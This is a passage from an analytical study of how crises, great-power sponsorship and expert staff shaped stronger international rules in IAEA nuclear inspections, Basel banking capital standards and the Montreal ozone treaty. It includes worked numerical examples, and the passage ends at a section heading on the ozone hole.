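The Board acted quickly at first. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that the IAEA had to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It also confirmed the agency's right to special inspections and told states to submit designs of new plants earlier. In June 1993, after a standing group of advisers had recommended further measures, the Board asked Blix for concrete proposals.

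His staff responded that December with Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and two-year schedule. They studied the cost, technical value and legal basis of each possible measure, and some twenty governments helped by hosting trials or lending experts. The trials addressed the objection that wider declarations would create too much paperwork for national officials. Canada's officials needed two person-months to complete a trial declaration, and Finland's needed three person-weeks.

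The legal work was more delicate because the existing agreements were open to interpretation. The IAEA had a duty to verify that a country had no undeclared material, and the agreements could be read as giving it whatever powers it needed to do so or only the powers the text spelled out. The staff took a position in between, going through the measures one at a time and marking where they thought the agency needed more authority. In June 1995 they split the package of measures in two to speed things up.

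| | Part 1: under existing agreements | Part 2: with new consent from states |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Questionnaires on national accounting systems; details of closed nuclear plants | Wider declarations, including nuclear-related work that uses no nuclear material |
| Environmental samples | At places inspectors could already enter | At the additional places opened to them |
| Access | Unannounced routine inspections at agreed points | The rest of nuclear sites, and other nuclear-related locations |

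The Board "took note" of Blix's plan to go ahead with Part 1 but did not formally approve it. It urged states to cooperate, on the understanding that the staff would consult each government about the details. Barnett and Finnemore describe how officials gain authority by settling what words mean. This episode fits their account well, although the Board kept the final say over what the agreements meant.

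The IAEA's 1996 report of the same title describes the staff's progress on this basis. They had a new laboratory for environmental samples, expected by September to have trained about 100 inspectors to collect them, and were receiving pictures from a Swiss storage vault by satellite. Getting answers from governments was harder than reinterpreting a rule. The staff had sent their questionnaire to 59 states and two regional inspection systems, but only 25 replies had come back by the end of July.

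Part 2 needed a new legal text, and the staff also wrote the first draft of it. They presented the draft in December 1995, revised it after comments and submitted a formal version for the Board's meeting in June 1996. The Board then gave it to a committee open to all member states, where representatives of 61 countries went through it article by article that July. The Board approved the final Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

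### What the protocol adds

An Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state signs on top of its existing safeguards agreement. It is meant to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021).

A state must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, every building on a nuclear site, its nuclear plans for the next ten years, and research on making nuclear fuel, even if it uses no nuclear material. Analysts can then compare the declaration with trade records and satellite images to look for the people, parts and uranium that a secret programme would need.

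Inspectors may go to more places. They can visit any building on a nuclear site, and other declared locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The state may hide commercial or military secrets, for example by covering equipment, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

The protocol also allows environmental sampling in more places. Plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium release tiny particles, which settle on surfaces and are very hard to remove completely. An inspector wipes a wall or a machine with a cloth, and a laboratory measures what is on it. If a plant's operator has declared uranium enriched to 4 percent and the cloth carries particles at 60 percent, the operator has to explain the difference. The IAEA may choose to sample places outside the declaration, though the state can offer an alternative if it cannot provide access. Sampling across wide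 areas of a country needs separate approval from the Board.

Governments accepted most of the staff's design but softened parts of it. The 1995 proposals would have let inspectors arrive without notice, where useful, at the locations in a state's wider declaration. Under the final text, inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting.

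### Separating the three drivers

The United States backed the IAEA throughout. It sponsored the agency's creation, helped to make inspections compulsory through the NPT and supplied intelligence in 1991 and 1993. It also pays up to a quarter of the regular budget and makes voluntary contributions, according to Findlay's chapter for Microsoft. But the United States had been the IAEA's main backer for more than thirty years before Iraq without closing the gap in inspections, so its support alone cannot explain why the reform came in the 1990s.

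Voluntary contributions helped pay for the reform. The staff expected Programme 93+2 to cost $5.3 million in 1997, including $1.1 million from voluntary contributions, and $6.5 million in 1998, including $2.3 million. They did not want to depend on donors, and argued that the regular budget, to which every member contributes, should cover the costs of a statutory duty.

The timing suggests that the discoveries in Iraq prompted the reform. The drafters of the model agreement had seen the problem around 1970, but little happened for two decades. After the discoveries, the Board acted in less than a year. The failure was also specific enough to shape the reform. Inspectors had missed buildings near the ones they visited, and the protocol let them into such buildings. An earlier shock had led to no comparable change. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards, which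 showed how little it trusted them, but governments left the inspection rules much as they were.

Blix's staff wrote most of the content, and without their legal analysis the Part 1 measures might have had to wait for the protocol too. But they did this work after 1991, at the Board's request. If secretariats could strengthen institutions by themselves, we would expect the staff to have pressed for these powers throughout the 1980s and gained some of them. In those years, the IAEA's techniques for checking declared material improved far more than its ability to find undeclared material or activities.

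### Chernobyl: binding rules without inspectors

The Chernobyl accident is a test of how a shock affects the same agency. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, governments adopted two conventions. If a state has an accident whose fallout could cross borders, the first convention requires it to promptly notify the IAEA and the countries at risk. The second sets out how a country can ask for help after an accident, but leaves other countries free to decline.

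Such speed was possible because experts working through the IAEA had already prepared voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Chernobyl was a permissive condition in Soifer's sense, because it made governments willing to turn those guidelines into binding law.

Neither convention covered reactor safety. Governments adopted binding rules on it only in 1994, in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. The convention sets general duties, such as having an independent regulator, and relies on peer review, in which members assess one another's national reports at a meeting every three years. It has no compulsory inspections or penalties. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment with stricter requirements for reactor design, but in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

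Findlay calls such arrangements "incentive regimes" because they ask states to do their best and offer them advice and help. He points out that none of the reforms after Chernobyl or Fukushima included intrusive measures such as on-site inspections. He thinks the IAEA's visiting missions have improved national practice over the years, but that the agreed standards tend to be only as strict as the least willing member will accept.

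The likeliest reason safety inspections stayed voluntary after Chernobyl is that compulsory ones would have covered the nuclear powers' own power stations, including about a hundred reactors in the United States. The NPT, by contrast, made inspections compulsory for other countries and exempted the nuclear powers that sponsored it. Neither a weaker shock nor a lack of expertise explains the difference, since Chernobyl was at least as visible as the discoveries in Iraq and the IAEA had expert staff in both safety and safeguards.

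### A voluntary protocol, and Iran in 2026

Signing an Additional Protocol is voluntary, but a state that brings one into force is legally bound by it. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998 but did not bring it into force until January 2009, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria have never joined. Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for all states, according to the Japanese site Hiroshima for Peace.

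About 146 states had a protocol in force in 2026. In June 2025 the IAEA counted 144, along with 47 states that had safeguards agreements but no protocol. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) adds Guinea and Somalia to the 144. The total could be slightly lower, because the Australian Embassy in Vienna reported only comprehensive agreements for those two.

Joining doesn't bring immediate assurance either. For a country with both agreements, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to the EU in June 2026, the IAEA had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

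Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but has never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021. Inspectors used the extra access in 2019 and 2020 to take samples at places Iran had not declared, and found traces of processed uranium. On 12 June 2025 the Board ruled that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites, a finding recalled in a later resolution text (IAEA, 2026). Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States later joined.

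Inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day but had to cancel. Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025. Fighting stopped all field inspections again in February 2026. In June 2026, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspections had resumed with a single visit to the Bushehr power station.

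Bushehr was still the only site in Iran that the IAEA inspected in the quarter before its Board met in November 2026, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Nobody outside Iran has verified the country's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent since the bombing began, although IAEA guidelines call for a check every month. Grossi has said that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

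Iran says that talks on inspections cannot proceed while the American president threatens further attacks. Iran's legal obligations have not changed, and the EU insists that it cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. But the IAEA cannot force Iran to admit inspectors, and the United States, the agency's most important sponsor, has given Iran a reason to keep them out.

The discoveries in Iraq were the main cause of the tougher inspections of the 1990s, and Blix's staff came up with most of the measures. American and Soviet sponsorship had brought about the earlier and larger step of making inspections compulsory.

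## Banking from 1974: the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

On 26 June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. The banking day was over in Germany but had barely begun in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks and never received the dollars they were owed. Banks grew nervous about paying first, and the currency markets stayed unsettled for months. Herstatt was small, but other banks were in trouble too. Franklin National Bank in New York had run into serious difficulties in May, and that summer the Israel-British Bank, which had a subsidiary in London, collapsed after a fraud.

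Nobody was responsible for supervising the whole of a bank that operated in several countries. So at the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, created what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. They housed it at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves central banks. The committee had no treaty and no powers. Its conclusions have no legal force and were never meant to have any, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* points out.

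The Basel Committee had hardly any staff. Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, reports that 127 people attended its meetings between 1975 and 1987, and only seven came from the BIS. The others were officials from central banks and regulators in twelve countries. They met three or four times a year, had dinner with the chairman and compared how they did their jobs. They did not aim to harmonise their rules.

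### Who supervises a foreign bank?

The committee's first product was an agreement, later known as the Concordat, on how countries divide the supervision of international banks. Huib Muller of the Dutch central bank wrote the first draft in May 1975, and the committee sent a revised version to the governors that October. Under the agreement, if a Dutch bank opens a branch in London, British supervisors mainly check whether the branch has enough cash to meet withdrawals, and Dutch supervisors check whether the bank as a whole owns more than it owes. If the Dutch bank sets up a separate British company instead, British supervisors do most of both checks.

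Muller kept the text vague on purpose, because exact rules would have taken years to negotiate. The governors did not publish it until 1979.

Assessing each company in a banking group separately left a gap. Suppose a parent bank has 50 million of its owners' money and 1,000 million of assets, a ratio of 5 percent. It puts some of that money into a subsidiary in a lightly regulated country, and the subsidiary borrows enough to buy 500 million of further assets. The group now has 1,500 million of assets and the same 50 million of owners' money, a ratio of 3.3 percent, but a supervisor who looks only at the parent still sees 5 percent.

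In October 1977 another Dutch official, Hugo Coljé, proposed that home supervisors should examine a parent bank and its subsidiaries as a single balance sheet, a practice called consolidation. Most members agreed within a year, and the governors endorsed the idea in December 1978. According to Drach, a Swedish delegate who could not persuade his colleagues in Stockholm asked for a report to the governors because it would carry more weight with them. Some Swiss banks resisted, because counting their subsidiaries revealed that they were short of capital. By 1981 the United States and the Netherlands were applying the principle, Germany was relying on a gentlemen's agreement with its banks, and France allowed consolidation without requiring it.

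Consolidated supervision is the best evidence in banking that experts can harden rules by themselves. No bank failure forced it onto the agenda in 1977, and no great power made threats over it. The experts were national officials, though, so the episode fits Haas's account of professional networks better than the idea of a secretariat expanding its own mandate. Much of the idea came from a group of European supervisors that included several of the committee's delegates. The rule became legally binding in Europe only in 1983, through a directive of the European Community, which, unlike the committee, could make law.

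The committee also revised the Concordat after later bank failures. Banco Ambrosiano of Milan collapsed in 1982, leaving large debts at a holding company in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials said they were not responsible for supervising the company because it was not a bank, while the Italian authorities protected depositors in Milan but refused to cover the Luxembourg debts. The 1983 revision added the principle of consolidated supervision, under which supervisors assess a banking group's worldwide business as a whole. It also made clear that the Concordat did not cover who should lend to a bank in an emergency, a question the governors had always found too delicate.

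The revised text still did not say exactly which country counted as a bank's home. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International exploited that gap, and regulators closed the bank in 1991 after a huge fraud. The committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards for supervising international banks. As with the failure of nuclear inspections in Iraq, each banking failure was specific enough for regulators to see what needed fixing.

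### Six years of talks about developing-country debt

After oil prices rose in 1973, oil exporters deposited much of their new income with Western banks, and the banks lent heavily to developing countries. From 1976 onwards the committee discussed country risk, the chance that a whole country's borrowers would stop paying at once. Supervisors sent the banks a questionnaire asking how they assessed this risk, and in 1981 a Belgian delegate told the committee that the exercise had been very useful in his talks with Belgian banks. But by 1982 the committee had taken no major decision on country risk.

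Another committee at the BIS was studying the same loans from the point of view of the whole economy, and the two groups got on badly, which made it harder to act. Many supervisors also thought that choosing borrowers was the bankers' job. The experts had the right information and met regularly for six years, but they did not limit the lending. Consolidation had changed how banks reported their business, whereas limits on lending would have reduced their profits.

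In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up its debt payments, and other Latin American countries soon followed. By then the nine largest American banks had lent developing countries more than twice the banks' own capital.

### Congress, Volcker and the agreement of 1987

A bank's capital is roughly the money that belongs to its owners, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Bankers often prefer to have less of it, because the same profit split among fewer shareholders gives each a better return. A bank with little capital can therefore offer cheaper loans than a competitor with more. Japanese banks had much lower capital ratios than American ones, and by the 1980s they controlled about an eighth of all banking assets in the United States.

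The debt crisis drew American politicians into bank regulation. The International Monetary Fund needed more money to lend to the debtor countries, and in 1983 the Reagan administration asked Congress for the American share. Many members of Congress saw the request as a bailout for reckless banks. Congress approved the money but, in the International Lending Supervision Act, also told regulators to set minimum capital levels. Amrein (2024), in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, writes that Congress feared putting American banks at a disadvantage and asked for similar requirements abroad.

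In Basel in 1984, Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the American central bank), suggested that every bank should have capital worth at least 5 percent of its assets. The other governors refused, but they gave the committee a new mandate to work on making capital rules more alike. They also let its chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, make recommendations without every member's support, and brought more supervisory expertise into the secretariat. According to Drach, Japan, France and Germany opposed the exercise.

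The staff's role grew because the leading power had given the committee a difficult task. The committee spent almost three years comparing national definitions of capital and calculating how each country's banks would score, but could not agree.

In January 1987 the United States and Britain bypassed the committee and announced their own capital standard. New York and London were the two most important centres of international banking, and any large foreign bank needed to do business in both. The two countries implicitly threatened to demand the same capital from foreign banks that wanted to open or expand there. This pressure was aimed mainly at Japan, which joined the arrangement later that year. The other members then faced a common standard among the largest financial powers. The committee agreed on a framework in December 1987, and the governors approved the Basel Capital Accord in July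 1988.

### How the 8 percent rule worked

The accord required banks to have capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets by the end of 1992, after adjusting the assets for risk. Each asset received a weight, and safer assets counted for less. Here is how the rule would apply to an imaginary bank:

| Asset | Amount (millions) | Risk weight | Counts as (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of rich-country governments | 200 | 0% | 0 |
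| Loans to rich-country banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Loans to companies | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 570 |

The bank needs capital equal to 8 percent of its 570 million in weighted assets, or 45.6 million. At least half of that must be core capital, meaning shareholders' money and published reserves. If the bank moves 200 million from company loans into government bonds, its weighted assets fall to 370 million and it needs only 29.6 million. Under Volcker's 5 percent proposal, it would have needed 50 million in both cases.

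The weights were crude. A loan to a thriving company counted the same as a loan to one near bankruptcy, so a bank could take more risk without needing more capital. But the rule was far more exact than anything the committee had produced before, and an outsider could check whether a bank met it.

The accord defined capital in a way that gave each of the main members something it needed. Banks could count some subordinated debt (bonds that a failed bank repays only after its depositors), and many American and British banks would have fallen short without it. The accord also allowed hidden reserves, which Swiss banks had counted since 1961. Japanese banks could include 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings, and these gains were very large during the boom of the late 1980s.

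The 8 percent figure was also a compromise. Amrein cites earlier suggestions of 10 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1987. Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote the standard history of the committee, thinks 8 percent "emerged naturally", because most banks' ratios already fell between 7 and 10 percent.

### Four explanations of the 1988 accord

Ethan Kapstein's *Governing the Global Economy* (1994) stresses a shared fear of instability. Big banks had lent so much to each other that a collapse in one country could spread to the rest, and no country wanted to impose strict rules if its competitors did not. Kapstein also argues that the United States and Britain led the push for an agreement. But Japan, France and Germany faced the same danger from 1982 and still opposed common rules, which weakens his account.

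Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), trace the international capital standard to Congress. American voters wanted banks punished for the debt crisis, while the banks complained that tougher rules would lose them business to the Japanese. An international standard let politicians satisfy both groups by passing part of the cost to foreign banks. This explains why a law about lending to Latin America contained a clause about other countries' capital rules, but it explains less about the final text. Japan's allowance for share gains meant that the rule cost Japanese banks little until the Tokyo market crashed in 1990.

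Other scholars give more weight to the size of the American and British markets. Beth Simmons argues in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) that a dominant financial centre can choose its own rules and leave other countries to decide whether to copy them. Most had good reason to copy a capital standard, since investors would charge more to lend to a bank that fell below it. David Singer's *Regulating Capital* adds that powerful regulators act when a crisis at home pushes them to tighten the rules but foreign competition would put their banks at a disadvantage if they tightened alone. An international standard reduces that disadvantage by holding foreign banks to the same rules. Singer's account fits the dates well, since the Federal Reserve took little interest in common capital rules during the 1970s and pressed for them once Congress had acted.

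Goodhart and Drach pay more attention to the supervisors. Bank supervision was so technical that the governors could not have written the reports, and they usually left the committee alone. The members' standing as experts came mostly from professional experience, since few had doctorates and nobody offered formal training in supervision. Supervisors in national agencies and European working groups had also developed the method of weighting assets by risk before the committee took it up.

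These explanations mostly cover different parts of how the accord came about. Supervisors provided the method, and the debt crisis gave Congress a reason to demand action. American and British pressure then ended a deadlock that three years of expert work had failed to resolve. I think the accord would have been least likely to appear by 1988 without that pressure, because the committee already had the method and a mandate in 1986 but was making no progress.

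### Would the accord have prevented the earlier failures?

Critics of the view that financial instability led to the 1988 accord point out that its rules would not have prevented most earlier bank failures. The accord covered only credit risk, the danger that borrowers do not repay, and few of the famous failures had begun with unpaid loans.

Herstatt, for example, lost 470 million marks on foreign exchange and had total assets of about 2.07 billion, according to a review of bank failures that the Basel Committee published in 2004. Even if every asset had carried the full risk weight, the 8 percent rule would have required only about 166 million marks of capital, little more than a third of the losses. Franklin National also lost money on foreign exchange and then lost its funding, while fraud brought down the Israel-British Bank and Banco Ambrosiano. The committee did not add a capital charge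 for exchange rates and other market risks until 1996, 22 years after Herstatt failed.

The finding only partly supports the critics. It holds for the failures that led governors to create the committee, and the accord was a poor response to those. But by 1984 regulators were worried about another debt crisis, and the accord was a plausible response to that. A bank had to put up 8 of capital for every 100 it lent to Mexico, so it could not keep expanding such loans without raising money from its owners. Continental Illinois, a big American bank that the government rescued in 1984, had also made bad loans of the kind the rule covered.

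The accord soon spread beyond the Committee's members, and virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted it, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. The rules were much more precise than before and most countries complied, but the accord was still not binding under international law.

### A forum after the Asian crisis

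The next crisis began in Thailand in July 1997 and spread to Indonesia, South Korea and other Asian economies as foreign banks refused to renew short-term loans. The capital rules may have made such loans more attractive to lenders. A loan of more than a year to a bank outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, carried a risk weight of 100 percent. A shorter loan carried a weight of only 20 percent, so the lender needed a fifth as much capital.

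The G7, the seven large rich democracies, asked Hans Tietmeyer, the head of Germany's central bank, what to change. Britain had suggested a much stronger permanent regulator, but Tietmeyer saw no need for sweeping new institutions. His report led to the Financial Stability Forum, which first met in April 1999. It brought together the G7's finance ministries, central banks and regulators with the IMF, the World Bank and specialist groups such as the Basel Committee. Its secretariat at the BIS had fewer than ten people. The forum compiled a list of important standards, including those of the Financial Action Task Force on money laundering, but could not make anyone follow them.

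Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea did not get seats. The G7 governments mostly blamed the crisis on weak banks and poor supervision in Asia, so they wanted Asian countries to adopt existing standards and saw less need to change their own. G7 finance ministers had already called for better supervision in emerging markets before the crisis, in a 1996 report, and a year later the Basel Committee published 25 core principles for it.

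The danger reached the United States in September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. But the Federal Reserve arranged a private rescue within days, and the pressure for stricter rules faded.

### A stronger board after 2008

Banking rules kept getting more precise between the two crises, but not necessarily stricter. In 1999 the Basel Committee proposed replacing the 1988 accord, and in 2004 it published the new version, Basel II, which let the biggest banks use their own models to estimate risk. Supervisors had good technical reasons to want finer measurements, and the large banks liked the prospect of needing less capital. Andrew Walter, a political scientist quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, objects that this in effect outsourced the weighing of risk to the banks.

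American banks were still mostly using the 1988 rules when the mortgage market collapsed in 2007, so Basel II cannot explain much of the American crisis. The older rules may have contributed. A bank that sold its mortgages to investors no longer had to hold capital against them, and Marc Levinson, an economist and journalist, argues that this encouraged banks to package and sell loans. The crisis also exposed the danger of a bank losing its funding, which the capital rules had not addressed. In 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns had enough capital by the official measure but ran out of willing lenders.

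In April 2009, about six months after Lehman Brothers failed, the leaders of the G20 turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. All the G20 countries now had seats, including China, India and Brazil. The board received a charter, a broader mandate and a larger secretariat. Even later, though, it had only about thirty to forty staff, many on loan from national authorities, compared with around 3,000 at the IMF. Mario Draghi, then head of Italy's central bank, was the first chair. Mark Carney, who has since proposed a board for technology, held the post from November 2011 to late 2018, first as governor of the Bank of Canada and then of the Bank of England.

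The Basel Committee also admitted the large emerging economies in 2009, and wrote the new bank rules, Basel III. It published the main text in December 2010, 27 months after Lehman's collapse, whereas the 1988 accord had taken almost six years from Mexico's announcement. The United States, Britain and Switzerland pushed for high minimum capital requirements, while Germany, which had many poorly capitalised public banks, wanted lower ones and more time.

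Basel III raised the minimum for the best kind of capital, ordinary shareholders' money, from 2 to 4.5 percent of weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5 percent. The imaginary bank with 570 million of weighted assets had needed 11.4 million of such capital. It now needed 39.9 million to avoid limits on its dividends. Banks also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The committee also set a minimum for capital as a share of total, unweighted assets. This was Volcker's idea from 1984, but at 3 percent instead of 5.

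### Why the two crises had different results

The Asian crisis was a disaster mainly for countries outside the G7, while the 2008 crisis started in the United States and cost American and European governments huge sums. These governments had the power to strengthen the rules. They had to explain to voters why they were rescuing banks, and they wanted stricter rules for those banks without giving foreign competitors an advantage. Congress had been in much the same position in 1983.

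The membership changed for a more practical reason. In 1999 the G7 could plausibly manage global finance by itself, but ten years later it needed China and other large emerging economies to keep spending and trading, and they expected a say in return. Because the 1999 forum already existed, with staff and specialist groups in place, the leaders could enlarge it quickly instead of negotiating a new body.

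The board is stronger than the forum mainly because its members agree to apply international standards and to submit to peer review and regular IMF assessments. Since 2011 the board has also published a yearly list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. The Basel standards require those banks to hold extra capital, so being listed has a measurable cost for each bank.

The Financial Stability Board remains very weak in law. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and its members decide by consensus. It became an association under Swiss law in 2013, which gave it a legal identity but no authority over any government. It cannot fine a member, inspect a bank or settle a dispute. In 2011 it publicly named Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative, but neither country mattered much to world banking.

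### Published reviews

Since 2012, the Basel Committee has checked whether members' national rules match its standards. Teams from other member countries compare the national text with the Basel text, judge how much any differences matter and publish a grade. By 2016 the committee had reviewed every member's risk-based capital rules. Many governments corrected their rules during their reviews, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

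The reviews have worked less well when a large member wanted to keep its exceptions. In 2014 the reviewers found the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because it required too little capital against some loans to small firms and some derivatives. The EU had granted those exceptions deliberately and kept the main ones. Publishing a review can embarrass a government into fixing an oversight, but the committee can do nothing more to a government that knowingly departs from the standard.

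### The United States and the final Basel III rules

The committee completed Basel III in 2017 with a limit on how far a bank can reduce its requirements by using its own models. A bank's weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give 570 million and the bank's model gives 350 million, the bank must use at least 413 million.

The United States adopted most of the 2010 package in 2013, but by early December 2026 it had still not put the 2017 rules into effect. Regulators proposed a version in July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank and several other American banks failed. They estimated that it would raise the affected banks' core capital requirements by 16 percent. The banks fought it hard, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a softer version with a 9 percent rise for the largest banks (both figures are from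 EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). Neither version became law, even though the bank failures of 2023 were sudden and highly visible.

On 19 March 2026 the regulators proposed a new package, which Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls their second full attempt. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), says it formally rescinds the 2023 plan. This time Deloitte, in *US Basel III endgame 2026*, expects capital requirements to fall across the industry, because the package lowers some risk weights and shrinks the extra buffers. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote before the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The board has scheduled it for 10 December, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*.

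Other governments have waited for Washington. The European Union postponed the part of the rules covering trading, and Britain moved its start date to January 2027, both citing uncertainty about American plans. Neither wants to burden its own banks with rules that American banks escape. This is Singer's dilemma without a powerful regulator to resolve it. The published standard has not changed, but the Basel Committee has no power to end the delays and can only report them.

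Crises repeatedly gave governments a reason to tighten banking rules, and supervisors wrote most of those rules. But the rules became strict worldwide standards mainly when the United States, usually with Britain, wanted foreign banks to meet them too.

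## Ozone and climate from 1985: two treaty systems compared

In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers used these cheap, stable chemicals in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone, and the companies that made CFCs disputed the theory.

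The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), a small agency in Nairobi, took up ozone depletion. Its governing council set up a negotiating group in 1981, and the first specific proposal to control CFCs followed in 1983, according to *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, the UN's own history. UNEP later helped put climate change on the agenda. Governments began with the same kind of general treaty for both problems.

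The ozone talks stalled over whose industry would have to change. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community had capped its production capacity well above what its factories were making and wanted everyone to adopt a cap. The convention that governments signed in Vienna in March 1985 therefore set no limits on CFCs. It committed them mainly to research and cooperation, though they agreed to keep negotiating.

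### How the Montreal Protocol works

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Members had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 percent from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply.

Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (weight 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) in 1986. Its weighted total is 1,400, which it has to halve to 700. It could give up CFC-113 and keep using 700 tonnes of CFC-12, or cut both by half.

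The protocol also has an unusual rule that lets a two-thirds majority speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, subject to some conditions about which countries are in the majority. The new dates bind every member. Only adding new chemicals requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Governments used both methods. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

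Three further devices made the rules hard to ignore:

- **Trade limits.** Members stopped buying the listed chemicals from non-members, and later stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. South Korea, which exported such products, joined in 1992.
- **A fund.** China and India refused to join unless rich countries paid the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The London meeting created a fund for this, and both countries joined within about two years. By 2002 it had paid out roughly $1.5 billion to more than 100 countries, according to Bauer (2007), in *The Ozone Secretariat*.
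- **A compliance procedure.** A committee of ten members examines countries that miss their targets. Other members or the secretariat can raise a case, and so can the country itself. The full membership can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

Russia tested the compliance procedure in 1995, when it announced that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The members supported international funding for the conversion of its factories but restricted its CFC exports. Russia ended production in 2000.

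Obligation, precision and delegation all rose between 1985 and 1992, and behaviour changed too. World production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 tons in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

### Washington, the chemical firms and Mostafa Tolba

The United States entered the decisive talks in late 1986 asking for a freeze, followed by cuts of up to 95 percent. Its officials also worked on the hardest parts of the text. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that interviews American diplomats, one official recalls being the chief US negotiator on the production cuts and handling the articles on trade and developing countries. Meanwhile, bills in Congress would have restricted imports from countries that did not control CFCs.

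American support was not secure, however. Some of President Reagan's advisers tried to sabotage the talks, according to a HuffPost commentary on the memoir of Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator. Reagan sided with the negotiators in June 1987. His economic advisers had helped their case by concluding that the lives saved from skin cancer would be worth far more than the cuts would cost.

The United States could also be an obstacle. In 1990 the first Bush administration opposed new money for the fund until other governments and American companies persuaded it to give way. Years later, American strawberry growers and golf course managers got their government to seek exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone. Bauer reports that the United States repeatedly angered other delegations by withholding data on the companies that made the pesticide.

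The chemical industry changed its position in 1986, when an alliance of American CFC producers and users backed international limits. A lawsuit by environmentalists was pressing the US government to decide on new domestic rules, and rules that applied only in the United States would have shifted business to European competitors. American bankers had made the same complaint about capital requirements three years earlier. DuPont, the largest producer, also had a good chance of selling the substitutes.

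Falkner (2005) argues that companies with an interest in regulation are key to effective environmental agreements. The ozone case supports this, but the companies reacted to their government more than they led it, and they moved only after regulation at home had become likely. Dow Chemical resisted, and DuPont did not accept a complete phase-out until March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. The industry's change of position made it much easier for the United States to act as a sponsor.

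Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist who headed UNEP until 1992, gathered the heads of the main delegations in small private meetings and circulated compromise texts under his own name. The agreed cut of 50 percent was between what the Americans wanted and what the Europeans had offered. Bauer notes that Benedick thought even the Vienna Convention would not have come about without UNEP's ozone staff. *The Battle of Montreal* (2019) lists the United States and UNEP's energetic leadership among those chiefly responsible for the protocol.

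Tolba had run UNEP for about ten years when governments left Vienna without agreeing to limit CFCs. He achieved much more once the United States was pressing for deep cuts and its companies had stopped fighting all international controls.

### Did the ozone hole cause the treaty?

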